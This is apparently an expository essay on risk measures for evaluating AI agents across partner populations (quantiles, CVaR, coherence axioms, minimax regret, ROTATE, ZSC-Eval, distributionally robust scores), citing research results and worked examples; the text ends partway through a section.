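Protection in the middle range costs money, which leaves less wealth everywhere else, so in the worst markets the investor with the limit ends up poorer than the investor without one. Under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, Basak and Shapiro proved that the expected loss in those markets is at least as large as it would be without the limit. They also found that in markets close to the worst ones, the limited investor sometimes holds more shares than the unlimited one, gambling on getting back to the floor.

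Their remedy limits the expected size of the shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices. It is closely related to CVaR, though they chose it partly because it doesn't involve a quantile. An investor under this limit buys some protection against even the worst markets and ends up richer in them than an investor with no limit. According to *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, the original problem is less severe when prices can jump suddenly, because that risk pushes the investor towards protecting every outcome.

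Limited training effort creates a similar trade-off for a developer, although protection against each partner can't be bought at a known price. Suppose Agent A must score below 30 in at most 10% of encounters, but does so in 15%, all with exploiters or saboteurs. The easiest fix may be to raise its score with exploiters from 10 to 30 and ignore the saboteurs. If the retraining also lowered its score with saboteurs from 4 to −200, the agent would still pass, although its CVaR at 10% would have fallen from 7 to −85. This could happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards only the share of partners with whom the agent scores at least 30 provides no incentive to protect its scores with the rest.

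Bank regulation moved away from quantiles for related reasons. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, allowed large banks from January 1998 to use value at risk to set the capital they hold against market losses. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the committee decided in 2014 to replace value at risk with CVaR. The main argument for the change was that value at risk does not account for the size of losses beyond the quantile, so two banks could hold the same capital even if one faced a moderate loss in a crisis and the other faced ruin. Majumdar and Pavone also think the change reflects the influence of a list of properties that a sensible risk measure should have, not all of which value at risk satisfies.

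### CVaR as the average of the worst group

Li and colleagues start from the guarantee that CVaR gives for every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the population, whether or not the group is named. They look for the group of at least that size with the highest average loss. This group is the fraction α of people with the highest expected losses.

A worst-group average is easy to explain to people who know no statistics, but its value depends on how finely the evaluator divides partners into types. If the test had recorded exploiters and erratic partners as a single type, "difficult customers", Agent A's score with that type would be 40 and its CVaR at 10% would be 22 instead of 7. Merging types never lowers CVaR and can raise it, so a developer could improve the reported figure by using broader categories.

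At the other extreme, an evaluator could treat every user as a separate type. With only one or two episodes per user, however, the worst tenth would contain many people who were merely unlucky. Li and colleagues deal with this problem by estimating the expected loss from a person's attributes in two stages. Applied to an agent's users, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Split the users into two parts. With the first part, train a model to predict a user's loss from attributes such as language, experience and type of request.
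2. Apply the model to the second part and average the highest share α of its predictions.
3. Among the users in that highest share, find the average difference between actual and predicted losses, and add it to the result.
4. Repeat with the parts exchanged, or with more parts, and average the results.

The third step corrects for a prediction model that overestimates or underestimates how well the worst group does. Li and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the estimate's error shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, even if the prediction model's own error shrinks more slowly. The method can find only groups that the recorded attributes distinguish, so it would miss people writing in a second language if nothing in the data identified them.

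Li and colleagues tested the method on two prediction problems. The first used records of 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between people. Earlier work found that a simple linear model predicted the dose about as well on average as more complex ones. They found that this also held for the worst groups, down to 5% of patients, which supports choosing the simple model. But for all four models they compared, errors in the worst 5% were much larger than average, up to six times as large. Comparing the models only with each other would not have revealed this.

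The second problem was to identify land use from satellite images. Four models had accuracies of about 60% on images from the same years as the training data. By average loss, the best was a model called DenseNet IRM. By the loss in the worst groups, the best was CLIP WiSE-FT, which builds on a model trained with 400 million pairs of images and captions. Li and colleagues then checked all four on images from 2016 to 2018:

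| Model | Average loss, earlier images | Average loss, later images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 51% | 31% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 53% | 33% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 53% | 31% |

CVaR on the older images identified the model that held up best later, and the mean did not. This is encouraging, but it is one successful choice among four models, and the winner had far more varied training data than the others. Unlike an agent's partners, images also don't react to the model.

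### Six axioms for a summary

Majumdar and Pavone approach the choice by asking what any sensible measure of risk should satisfy. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. A formula for the deposit should meet six conditions, which they adapt from finance. In terms of partner scores, the conditions are:

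| Axiom | Requirement for partner scores |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | An agent that scores at least as well as another with every partner gets a summary at least as high |
| Translation invariance | Adding 5 points with every partner adds 5 points to the summary |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every score doubles the summary |
| Subadditivity | The summary of an agent's total over two tasks is at least the sum of the two separate summaries |
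| Comonotone additivity | If both tasks rank the partners in the same order, the summary of the total equals that sum |
| Law invariance | Only the distribution of scores matters, regardless of which partners get which scores |

The name "subadditivity" comes from costs, for which the inequality is reversed. The mean, the minimum and CVaR satisfy all six axioms, while the lower quantile satisfies all except subadditivity.

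Because of that exception, a developer could pass a quantile test more easily by submitting two services separately. Suppose an agent handles scheduling and purchasing for the same people. It scores 0 with 8% of them on scheduling, 0 with a different 8% on purchasing, and 100 otherwise. The 10% quantile is 100 for each task, so the two add up to 200. But 16% of people get a total of only 100, so the 10% quantile of the total is 100. Under the accident limits that Evans and Verlander criticised, merging two systems was what made it easier to pass. CVaR at 10% is 20 for each service and 100 for the total, so separate tests can't make the agent look better than a joint one.

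Comonotone additivity covers the case where the same 8% of partners fail on both tasks. Those partners get a total of 0, and the CVaR of the total is 40, the sum of the two tasks' CVaRs of 20 each. It is no higher than that sum because the failures are not spread across different partners.

Some evaluators penalise variability by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Majumdar and Pavone show that this can violate monotonicity. One controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, but its costs vary more. Mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so the second ranks as safer. Majumdar and Pavone say this measure satisfies only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance, since adding a constant to every cost leaves the variance unchanged.

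A distributionally robust score with a fixed uncertainty set always satisfies the first four axioms, but whether it satisfies the last two depends on the set. Worst-case regret violates law invariance because it compares each score with the best score attainable with that partner.

Law invariance is also the axiom that a safety evaluator has most reason to question, although Majumdar and Pavone think it should apply to any robot. It means that an agent that fails 5% of its partners gets the same summary, including the same CVaR over the whole mix, whether those partners are saboteurs or children. If the difference matters, the evaluator can make a separate claim about children or count harm to them more heavily in the score.

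The axioms also assume that scores can be added, as money can. Majumdar and Pavone state this assumption and doubt whether the two axioms about sums apply when a robot can't perform two tasks separately, such as keeping its torso upright and its gaze on a target. For an agent with a single job, the stronger objection to a lower quantile is that it ignores how low the scores below it fall, rather than that it violates subadditivity.

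An evaluator who can't settle on one level can use a weighted average of CVaR at different levels. Every measure that satisfies all six axioms has this form, with the mean and the minimum as CVaR at the two extreme levels. For example, giving equal weight to the mean and to CVaR at 10% produces 40.1 for Agent A, 42.0 for B and 42.3 for C. Agent C comes first although it leads on neither the mean nor CVaR at 10%, and its lead is small enough that slightly different weights would change the order. The weights therefore need the same kind of justification as α.

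### The case for quantiles

A quantile doesn't depend on how extreme the lowest scores are, which is an advantage when those scores are unreliable. In a test with 24 equally common partners, CVaR at 10% gives the lowest-scoring partner about 42% of the weight. A logging error that lowers that partner's score by 60 points therefore lowers CVaR by 25, but it doesn't change the 10% quantile, which is the third-lowest score. The −1,000 that Agent B might get with saboteurs could be a catastrophe or a fault in the scoring program. Repeating the test with saboteurs is the best way to find out, and an evaluator who can't do so may reasonably rely more on the quantile.

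Quantile claims are also easier to combine across populations than CVaR claims. Suppose an agent serves two countries with equal numbers of encounters. In the first, it scores 0 with 5% of partners and 60 with the rest. In the second, it scores 30 with everyone. CVaR at 10% is 30 in each country. When the countries are combined, the worst tenth consists of 2.5% of encounters at 0 and 7.5% at 30, so CVaR falls to 22.5. But if the agent scores below 30 with at most 10% of partners in each country, the same is true of the two combined, because the overall share is the average of the two national shares.

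Majumdar and Pavone describe a similar effect over time. A plan can have an acceptable CVaR from every situation the robot might be in after one step, but an unacceptable CVaR when assessed from the start. They suggest applying the risk measure again at each step, which removes the inconsistency but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

The two-country example also explains a well-known statistical objection to CVaR. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and the result. It rewards accuracy if the correct forecast has the lowest average penalty. One such rule, for the 10% quantile, gives a penalty of 0.9 for each point the result falls below the forecast and 0.1 for each point above it. The average penalty is lowest when 10% of results are below the forecast.

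No such rule exists for CVaR alone. If one did, a forecast of 30 would have the lowest average penalty in each of the two countries. The average penalty for the combined population is the average of the two national penalties, so 30 would also be the best forecast for the combined population, but the correct value is 22.5.

Although CVaR has no scoring rule of its own, one exists for forecasts of the quantile and CVaR together. Once the quantile is known, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns CVaR into an ordinary average, which is easy to score. The lack of a rule for CVaR alone matters when an auditor wants to compare two developers' forecasts over many months of changing conditions. It is not a reason to avoid calculating CVaR from test results.

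Quantiles have another advantage when agents work in a chain. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) studies systems that pass a job from one agent to the next, and defines the chain's loss as the largest loss of any agent in it. If the first agent exceeds a loss limit in at most 4% of runs and the second in at most 6%, the chain exceeds it in at most 10%, however the two kinds of failure are related. Shabadi and Alur use this bound to divide a total risk budget among agents and find a good chain without testing every combination. They can also approximate CVaR by averaging quantiles.

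Finally, some harms, such as collisions, either happen or don't, and for these Majumdar and Pavone accept limits on the probability of failure. If a score can only be 0 for failure or 1 for success, and a share p of partners cause failure, CVaR is 1 − p/α when p is below α and 0 otherwise, so it adds no information beyond p. Where harm varies in size and the records are reliable, these advantages of quantiles don't make up for ignoring the worst cases, and a quantile limit alone is a poor basis for a safety claim.

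### Reporting CVaR beside the mean

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) recommends that researchers who train agents to defend computer networks report a CVaR-based measure of risk, because the mean reward does not capture risk. It also recommends reporting how consistent results are within and between training runs.

Bates and colleagues compared ways of rewarding a defender during training. Standard rewards combine many penalties for compromised machines and for some of the defender's actions. The simpler alternatives give a point only when the network is in a good state, take one away only when it is in a very bad state, or do both. They trained 25 agents for each setting and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. To compare agents across rewards, they counted compromised machines, including those the attacker took over and the defender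 restored within a single step. Lower numbers are better, and the risk measure is the average over the worst 5% of episodes.

They used two simulators. In Yawning Titan, where the network was a simple line of 2 to 50 machines, the simple rewards for good states did better on both measures. Averaged over network sizes and orders of play, the reward that used both good and bad states led to 2.00 compromised machines on average and 2.16 in the worst 5% of episodes. The detailed reward led to 6.21 and 6.52. MiniCAGE, which simulates a company network of 13 machines in three sections, gave a different picture:

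| Training reward in MiniCAGE | Mean compromised machines | Average in the worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, good states only | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Simple, good and bad states | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Standard detailed reward | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Simple, bad states only | 2.77 | 3.64 |

The agents with the best mean have a much worse tail than those trained on the standard reward. The difference in means is small, and the 95% intervals for the first and third rows overlap. Bates and colleagues' conclusion that simple rewards produce defenders with lower risk holds for Yawning Titan but not for these results. The table supports their recommendation to report CVaR more strongly than it supports their recommendation to use simple rewards.

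The worst 5% of episodes in this study all involve one attacker with a fixed strategy, so they measure bad luck and are little guide to performance against unfamiliar opponents. In their work on robots, Queeney and Benosman instead average over chance within each environment and apply the risk measure to differences between environments, which corresponds to CVaR over partner scores. To do the same for network defence, researchers would need to test each defender against many attackers, average its results against each one, and then take the worst share of those averages. The CAGE 2 simulator, on which MiniCAGE is based, comes with two attackers, and Bates and colleagues used one.

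## Worst-case regret against the best response

Quantiles and CVaR summarize an agent's scores without accounting for how high a score was possible with each partner. Regret does account for this. The best response to a partner is the behaviour that achieves the highest attainable score with that partner, and the agent's regret is that score minus its own. Under minimax regret, the preferred agent is the one whose largest regret over all partners is smallest.

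Subtracting the three agents' scores from the best attainable ones gives these regrets:

| Partner type | Best attainable | Regret: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators | 90 | 0 | 24 | 8 |
| Unconditional cooperators | 95 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Erratic partners | 70 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Exploiters | 40 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Saboteurs | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| **Largest regret** | | **30** | **25** | **15** |

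Agent C ranks first, although its minimum is the lowest of the three. It comes within 15 points of the best possible result with every type of partner, while A falls 30 points short with exploiters and B falls 25 short with unconditional cooperators.

The partner shares have no effect on this ranking. Averaging regret over the partner mix would use the shares, but it would always rank agents exactly as their mean scores do. The best attainable scores average 79.0 whichever agent is under test, so each agent's average regret is 79.0 minus its mean score (5.8 for A, 19.0 for B and 9.4 for C). Regret can produce a different ranking from the mean only when the evaluator looks at its worst values. An evaluator who wants to keep the shares can average the worst tenth of regrets, as CVaR does with scores. Here that gives 30, 25 and 15 again, because each agent's worst partner type makes up at least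 a tenth of the mix.

### Savage's rule

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 for choosing an action without knowing which of several possible situations is the real one. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, gives the formula. With agents as the actions and partners as the situations, it becomes:

choose the agent that minimises the maximum over partners p of [ b(p) − s(p) ]

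Here s(p) is the agent's score with partner p, and b(p) is the best attainable score with that partner.

Savage was responding to the maximin rule, which picks the action with the best worst result. He called it "ultrapessimistic" because it can ignore any amount of evidence. Suppose an operator's present agent scores 50 with everyone, a replacement might average anything from 0 to 100, and the operator can run a trial first. If the operator plans to switch after a good trial, a worse agent might do well by luck and be adopted, so the plan's expected score is below 50 in some cases. Never switching guarantees 50, so an operator following maximin keeps the present agent whatever the trial shows. But never switching has a regret of 50 if the replacement would have averaged 100, so an operator following minimax regret uses the trial result. Manski notes that in common types of medical trial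 with equal groups, the minimax-regret choice is close to picking the treatment with the better average result.

The two rules agree when the best attainable score is the same with every partner. If it were always 100, regret would be 100 minus the score, and the agent with the highest minimum score would also have the smallest worst-case regret. In the running example, the best attainable scores range from 10 to 95, so the two rules can easily disagree.

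### Partners with whom nobody can do well

The main argument for worst-case regret is that a partner with whom every possible agent scores zero doesn't affect the ranking. Adding such a partner to the table would make the three agents tie on minimum score, but each agent's regret with that partner would be zero, so C would still rank first with a worst-case regret of 15.

Statisticians have the same problem when they fit one model to many groups. If one group has a very high unavoidable error, a method that minimises the worst group's error may serve that group alone, as Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*. In linear regression, a group's average squared error consists of two terms added together. The first depends on how far the model is from the group's own best model, and the second is error that no linear model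 can reduce. Subtracting the error of the group's own best model removes the second term.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example of how noise can mislead a worst-case measure. One source always produces 0.1. Another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is 0.5. The task is to choose a single estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, for both sources, and the loss is the squared error.

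| | Estimate 0.3 | Estimate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the steady source | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Loss with the noisy source | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Largest loss | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Largest regret | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The estimate of 0.6 has a lower worst-case loss than 0.3. But with the noisy source, 0.25 of each estimate's loss comes from the coin-flipping and would remain even with a perfect estimate. Regret leaves out this 0.25 and favours 0.3, which is off by 0.2 with both sources, while 0.6 is close for the noisy source and far off for the steady one. For an agent, the closest equivalent to the noisy source is an erratic partner, whose unpredictability lowers the best score any agent can reach.

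Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimax regret leads to what they consider the worse choice. The first of three candidates has losses of 0 and 1 in two settings, the second has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The third is almost as good as the second in one setting and much better in the other. But regret in the first setting is measured against the first candidate's loss of 0, so the largest regret is 0.5 for the second candidate and slightly more for the third. Minimax regret therefore selects the second. The same can happen in a test of agents with an unusually generous partner. If the best response does extremely well with that partner and no realistic agent comes close, small differences with that partner will decide the ranking.

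Subtracting the score of a fixed reference agent, such as the one already in use, is easier than finding a best response for every partner, but the results then depend on the reference. Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026) warn of this in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, which covers a similar method for medical and social experiments. Mo and colleagues add that this approach pulls the solution towards the reference. The reference's own worst change is always zero, so it beats any agent that does worse than it with even one partner. With Agent B as the reference, A's worst change is a loss of 28 points and C's is a loss of 10, so B wins, but A wins if A is the reference.

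### Low regret does not mean low harm

Measuring regret against the best response protects the ranking from hopeless partners, but it also hides the damage they do. If saboteurs could force every agent down to −1,000, Agent B's regret with them could still be zero. A safety claim about harm therefore needs the scores as well as the regrets, and an operator should consider keeping the agent away from any partner with whom the best attainable score is very low.

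The evaluator can include part of that decision in the regret by counting refusal as a possible behaviour. If declining the work is worth 30 points whoever the partner is, the best attainable score with saboteurs rises from 10 to 30, and regrets with them become 26 for A, 20 for B and 30 for C. The agents' largest regrets are now 30, 25 and 30, so B ranks first. The regrets changed even though the agents did not, so a report of a regret score should state which behaviours the benchmark allows.

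The best response suits one particular partner, but an agent may not know which partner it has met, so some regret may be unavoidable. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose different ones. One partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. An agent that knew which partner it had met could always succeed, but without that knowledge no agent can have zero regret with both. If success is worth 1, an agent can do no better than choose at random, which gives a largest regret of 0.5. Over ten rounds with the same partner, an agent could learn from the first round, and its regret would fall to about 0.05 a round. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a largest regret of 15 alone whether it is close to the lowest possible.

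### Searching for the partner with the largest regret

ROTATE trains agents for ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with strangers without agreeing on a plan beforehand. It alternates between training a new partner to maximise the current agent's regret and training the agent with all the partners generated so far. The whole team shares one score in these tasks, and Wang and colleagues call the agent's shortfall cooperative regret. Villin and colleagues have also trained agents to minimise regret.

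Searching for partners that cause high regret avoids hopeless ones but can still select a very bad one. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the partner chooses X or Y. After X, the team scores 5 whatever the agent does. After Y, the team scores 1 if the agent chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. X never causes regret, but Y does unless the agent always chooses A. The regret-maximising partner therefore chooses Y whenever the agent might choose B, and the team scores at most 1.

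They therefore limit the search to competent partners, those with whom the best response scores at least K. To enforce the limit, they reward the partner for the agent's regret plus λ times the best-response score. In the example, any λ above 0.25 makes X the partner's better choice. They prove that in general a λ of (K − m) / (M − K) is large enough, where M is the highest score any team can reach and m is the lowest score the current agent gets with any partner. If M is 100, m is 0 and K is 60, a λ of 1.5 is enough.

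Even a competent partner can learn sabotage. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The best response keeps its distance and gets a high score, so the robot counts as competent. An agent that comes too close once can achieve nothing afterwards, so its regret is large. Training partners to maximize regret measured only from the start of each episode encourages this, because a partner can behave well in every situation that the best response reaches and sabotage the task in all others. ROTATE also measures regret and competence from the middle of episodes, including situations that arise only with the focal agent, so sabotage in those situations lowers the partner's own reward.

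The test was a five-step game in which both players score 1 for matching choices and either can end the game for a penalty of 1 point. Partners trained for regret from the start of the episode were almost certain to end the game in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. ROTATE's partners almost never did so. Adding a competence reward to the simpler method helped only partly. With λ at 5, the average probability of ending the game was still 0.21.

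Whether a test should exclude such partners depends on the claim it is meant to support. Wang and colleagues assume that partners act in good faith, which suits a claim about how an agent works with colleagues in a kitchen. Low regret with those partners is not evidence of how the agent would fare with people who want it to fail.

ROTATE was compared with six other training methods on five Overcooked kitchens and a foraging game in which two agents collect apples. Each task had 9 to 13 competent test partners, and the score was the agent's result as a fraction of the estimated best-response result. ROTATE had the highest mean score in five of the six tasks. The next table gives each method's lowest score with any single test partner. Minimax Return follows the same procedure as ROTATE but generates partners that lower the agent's score instead of raising its regret.

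| Task | ROTATE | Minimax Return | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Cramped Room | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

Training against partners who lower the score worked worst where the task requires cooperation, as in Foraging and Forced Coordination. It worked best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can finish dishes alone and so loses little by preparing for the worst partner. ROTATE's lead over the best rival is small in several rows, and the 95% intervals overlap in Foraging, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination.

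With partners trained to imitate human players, ROTATE had the highest mean in only two of the five kitchens, but its mean never fell below 0.61. Three of the strongest other methods each fell to 0.43 or lower in at least one kitchen.

These results support using regret to find useful partners more than they support using minimax regret to choose an agent. ROTATE trains the focal agent on an equal-weight average over the generated partners. Wang and colleagues avoided concentrating on the worst partners because the agent might then train on regret that no agent can remove.

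### Ratios instead of differences

ZSC-Eval uses a ratio instead of a difference. Its best-response proximity score is the agent's result with a partner divided by the estimated best-response result, so the highest possible value is 1. Wang and colleagues introduced the score because mean return does not show how close an agent came to the best possible result, and because some partners are much more capable than others.

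Ratios and differences can rank agents in opposite orders:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Lowest ratio | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0 |

C loses 10 points with saboteurs, fewer than it loses with unconditional cooperators. But those 10 points were all that anyone could get, so its ratio is zero and it drops from first place to last. A ratio makes sense when partners care equally about their own results, however small the stakes. A difference is better suited to points that have the same value with every partner, such as money or injuries.

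Ratios also need a natural zero. Adding 100 to every score would leave all the regrets unchanged but raise C's lowest ratio from 0 to 0.91. When the scores are negated harms, a ratio has no useful meaning.

ZSC-Eval combines the ratios using the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. This makes comparisons between training methods steadier. With the five types counted equally, the interquartile mean is 0.75 for A and 0.84 for both B and C. It is unsuitable for a safety claim about the worst partners because it drops the quarter containing C's total failure with saboteurs. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the range of the middle half, but that range omits the same failures.

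The score ranks training methods much as human testing does. Wang and colleagues ranked five methods in two Overcooked kitchens by their results with people and with several kinds of artificial partner. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement with the human ranking was 0.90 in one kitchen and 1.00 in the other for ZSC-Eval's partners. It was 0.90 and 0.60 for partners trained to imitate people, and 0.70 and 0.10 for partners trained by playing with copies of themselves. Five methods in two kitchens is a small sample, and matching rankings do not show how badly any agent does with its worst partner.

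The score also showed that agents came less close to the best response with expert partners than with moderate ones. Raw returns can hide this weakness because an expert partner can raise the team's return even when the agent misses much of what was possible.

### Finding the best response

Both measures depend on the best-response score, which evaluators usually have to estimate. ZSC-Eval and ROTATE estimate it by training a separate agent with each partner through reinforcement learning. This takes at least one extra training run per partner, and in games with more than two players, ZSC-Eval trains an agent for every combination of partners. ROTATE trains each new partner and its best response from scratch, and lists this as a limitation because of the computation required and the possible bias in the regret estimates.

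The agent trained to approximate the best response may fall short of it, which makes the estimated regret too small. True regret can't be negative, yet ROTATE's estimates in Asymmetric Advantages stayed below zero after the eighth round of generating partners. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the focal agent's growing skill and partly to too little training in each round.

They checked their estimates for five partners in each of two tasks by training new best responses for twice as long. In Foraging, the new scores were higher by an average of about 1% of the maximum. In Counter Circuit, the average difference was only 0.9 points, but the new score was 23.4 points higher with one partner and 29.1 lower with another. A delivered dish is worth 20 points. Regrets in that kitchen peaked at 25 to 50 points, so the error with one partner can be almost as large as the regret. A worst-case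 score depends on a single partner, so its error isn't reduced by averaging across partners.

Such an error could change the result in the running example. If a longer search found a behaviour that scores 60 with exploiters instead of 40, regrets with exploiters would rise to 50 for A, 22 for B and 30 for C. B's largest regret would still be 25, so B would overtake C.

One partial remedy, used by Wang and colleagues, is to raise the estimated best-response score for a partner to match any tested agent that beats it. The evaluator then has to recalculate every earlier agent's regret with the new estimate.

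Finding a best response to a person is even harder, because nobody will sit through the thousands of episodes that training one takes. An evaluator can train against a model of a person instead, but any error in the model becomes an error in the benchmark. For their imitation partners, Wang and colleagues divided the agent's score by the score of the imitation model paired with a copy of itself, which is easier to measure but can be well below the best-response score.

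### Regret measured against rival agents

Savage's formula compares an action with the best of the available actions. If an evaluator treats the agents in a comparison as the available actions, the ranking can depend on which agents are included. Suppose Agent X scores 0 and 8 with two partners, and Agent Y scores 6 and 4. The best scores with the two partners are 6 and 8, so the largest regret is 6 for X and 4 for Y, and Y ranks first. Adding Agent Z, which scores 2 and 14, raises the best scores to 6 and 14. The largest regrets are then 6 for X, 10 for Y and 4 for Z, so X ranks ahead of Y even though their scores haven't changed.

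The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. On this view, a reasonable rule should not let an extra option change the choice among the others, a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes violations as very widespread under minimax regret. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a case in which a player is indifferent between three actions but strictly prefers one of the remaining two when the third is removed.

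Manski replies that breaking the condition matters only if it leads to worse results. When minimax regret picks a single option, no alternative is at least as good in every situation and better in some. This is a fair defence of using minimax regret for one decision between fixed options, but it is less helpful for a public ranking, where a developer could lower a competitor's rank by entering a third agent.

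Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker condition, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses as an axiom. New options can't change the choice among the old ones if they don't beat the best existing score in any situation. If Z scored 2 and 7, it would raise neither of the best scores, so Y would stay ahead of X.

A fixed best-response benchmark avoids the problem. If the true best attainable scores are 10 and 16, the largest regret is 10 for X and 12 for Y, whichever other agents enter. No entrant can raise the benchmark, because it is already the best score any possible agent could get. If the benchmark is estimated, regret again depends partly on who enters whenever an entrant beats the estimate.

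### Regret when interests conflict

In a purely cooperative task, the best response also gives the partner the best result it can get, given its behaviour. In a social dilemma, the best response may be to exploit the partner. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The best response to a partner who always cooperates is to defect, so an agent that cooperates has a regret of 1 per round, while one that defects has none.

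In the running example, the last 5 of the 95 points attainable with unconditional cooperators may come only from exploiting them. If so, an evaluator could set the benchmark at 90, the best score without exploitation. A's regret with these partners would drop to zero, and the largest regrets would be 30 for A, 24 for B and 10 for C.

Another reply is to measure regret in joint welfare, the sum of both players' scores. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) instead uses the partner's score alone. Its altruistic regret is the partner's score in a reference outcome minus the partner's actual score. The reference outcome is an equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing behaviour alone. If there are several equilibria, those that another equilibrium improves on for both players are excluded, and the reference is the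 remaining one that is worst for the partner. In this prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so the partner's reference score is 1.

| Partner | Agent | Regret in own score | Regret in joint welfare | Altruistic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Always cooperates | Defects | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Always defects | Cooperates | 1 | 0 | −4 |
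| Always defects | Defects | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Measuring regret in joint welfare stops penalising an agent for kindness, but it penalises self-defence. An agent that refuses to let a defector exploit it has a regret of 3, because giving in would produce a total of 5 points instead of 2. Altruistic regret flags an agent that exploits its partner and doesn't penalise self-defence, but it gives its lowest value to an agent that lets itself be exploited. Loftin and colleagues expect that in practical cooperation tasks, a good outcome for the partner will usually be good for the agent too. This doesn't hold when the partner is an exploiter, so an evaluator who expects such partners should report regret in the agent's own score and harm to the partner separately.

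Regret is also harder to measure when partners react to the agent. External regret is the extra payoff another action would have earned against the partner's recorded moves, so it doesn't account for how the partner would have reacted to that action. For example, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout earn 4 each per round. Defection would have earned 5 against the recorded moves, so the external regret is 1 per round, even though the partner would have retaliated. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) shows that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, any player whose average external regret shrinks towards zero must end up defecting almost all the time.

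*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines policy regret by comparing the agent with the best fixed policy, given the responses that policy would have provoked. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, the best response is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which scores 401. An agent that always cooperates scores 400, so its policy regret is 1 instead of 100. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018) prove that in some settings, doing well by either measure means doing badly by the other. They also show that this conflict disappears if the opponent uses a suitable learning algorithm. An evaluator can't assume that every partner does, so estimating regret requires new episodes with the partner rather than a replay of old ones.

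*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) considers this kind of regret over every strategy that a partner might follow. Even two possible strategies can make zero regret impossible. Suppose the partner either always cooperates or is a grim reciprocator, who never forgives a defection. The agent can't tell which until it defects. Over 100 rounds, an agent that never defects has a regret of 100 with the unconditional cooperator and 1 with the grim reciprocator. If it always defects, its regrets are 0 and 297. If it cooperates for 74 rounds and then defects for the rest, they are 74 and 75. Minimax regret therefore ranks this eventual betrayal above steady cooperation, because its worst-case regret is 75 rather than 100.

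## Scores that hold for every partner mix near the estimate

An error in the estimated partner mix can make the mean, the lower quantile and CVaR wrong even when every test score is right, while the minimum and worst-case regret ignore the mix altogether. A distributionally robust score is a compromise. It assumes that the true mix is somewhere near the estimate and reports the lowest mean over all the mixes that count as near:

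robust score = the minimum over mixes q in U of the sum of q × s

Here U is the uncertainty set, which many papers call the ambiguity set. The result is the mean if U contains only the estimate, and the minimum if U contains every mix of the tested partners. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

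An evaluator could instead assign a probability to each possible mix and average the mean scores. Because the mean score is linear in the partners' shares, the result is the ordinary mean under the average mix. This is a best guess, and the true mean may well be lower. A robust score is for people who want a guarantee. Kuhn and colleagues relate it to ambiguity aversion, many people's preference for betting on an urn with known proportions of coloured balls over one with unknown proportions.

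### Ways to measure distance between mixes

**Total variation** is the share of encounters that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in share. Finding the worst mix within a distance ε takes three steps:

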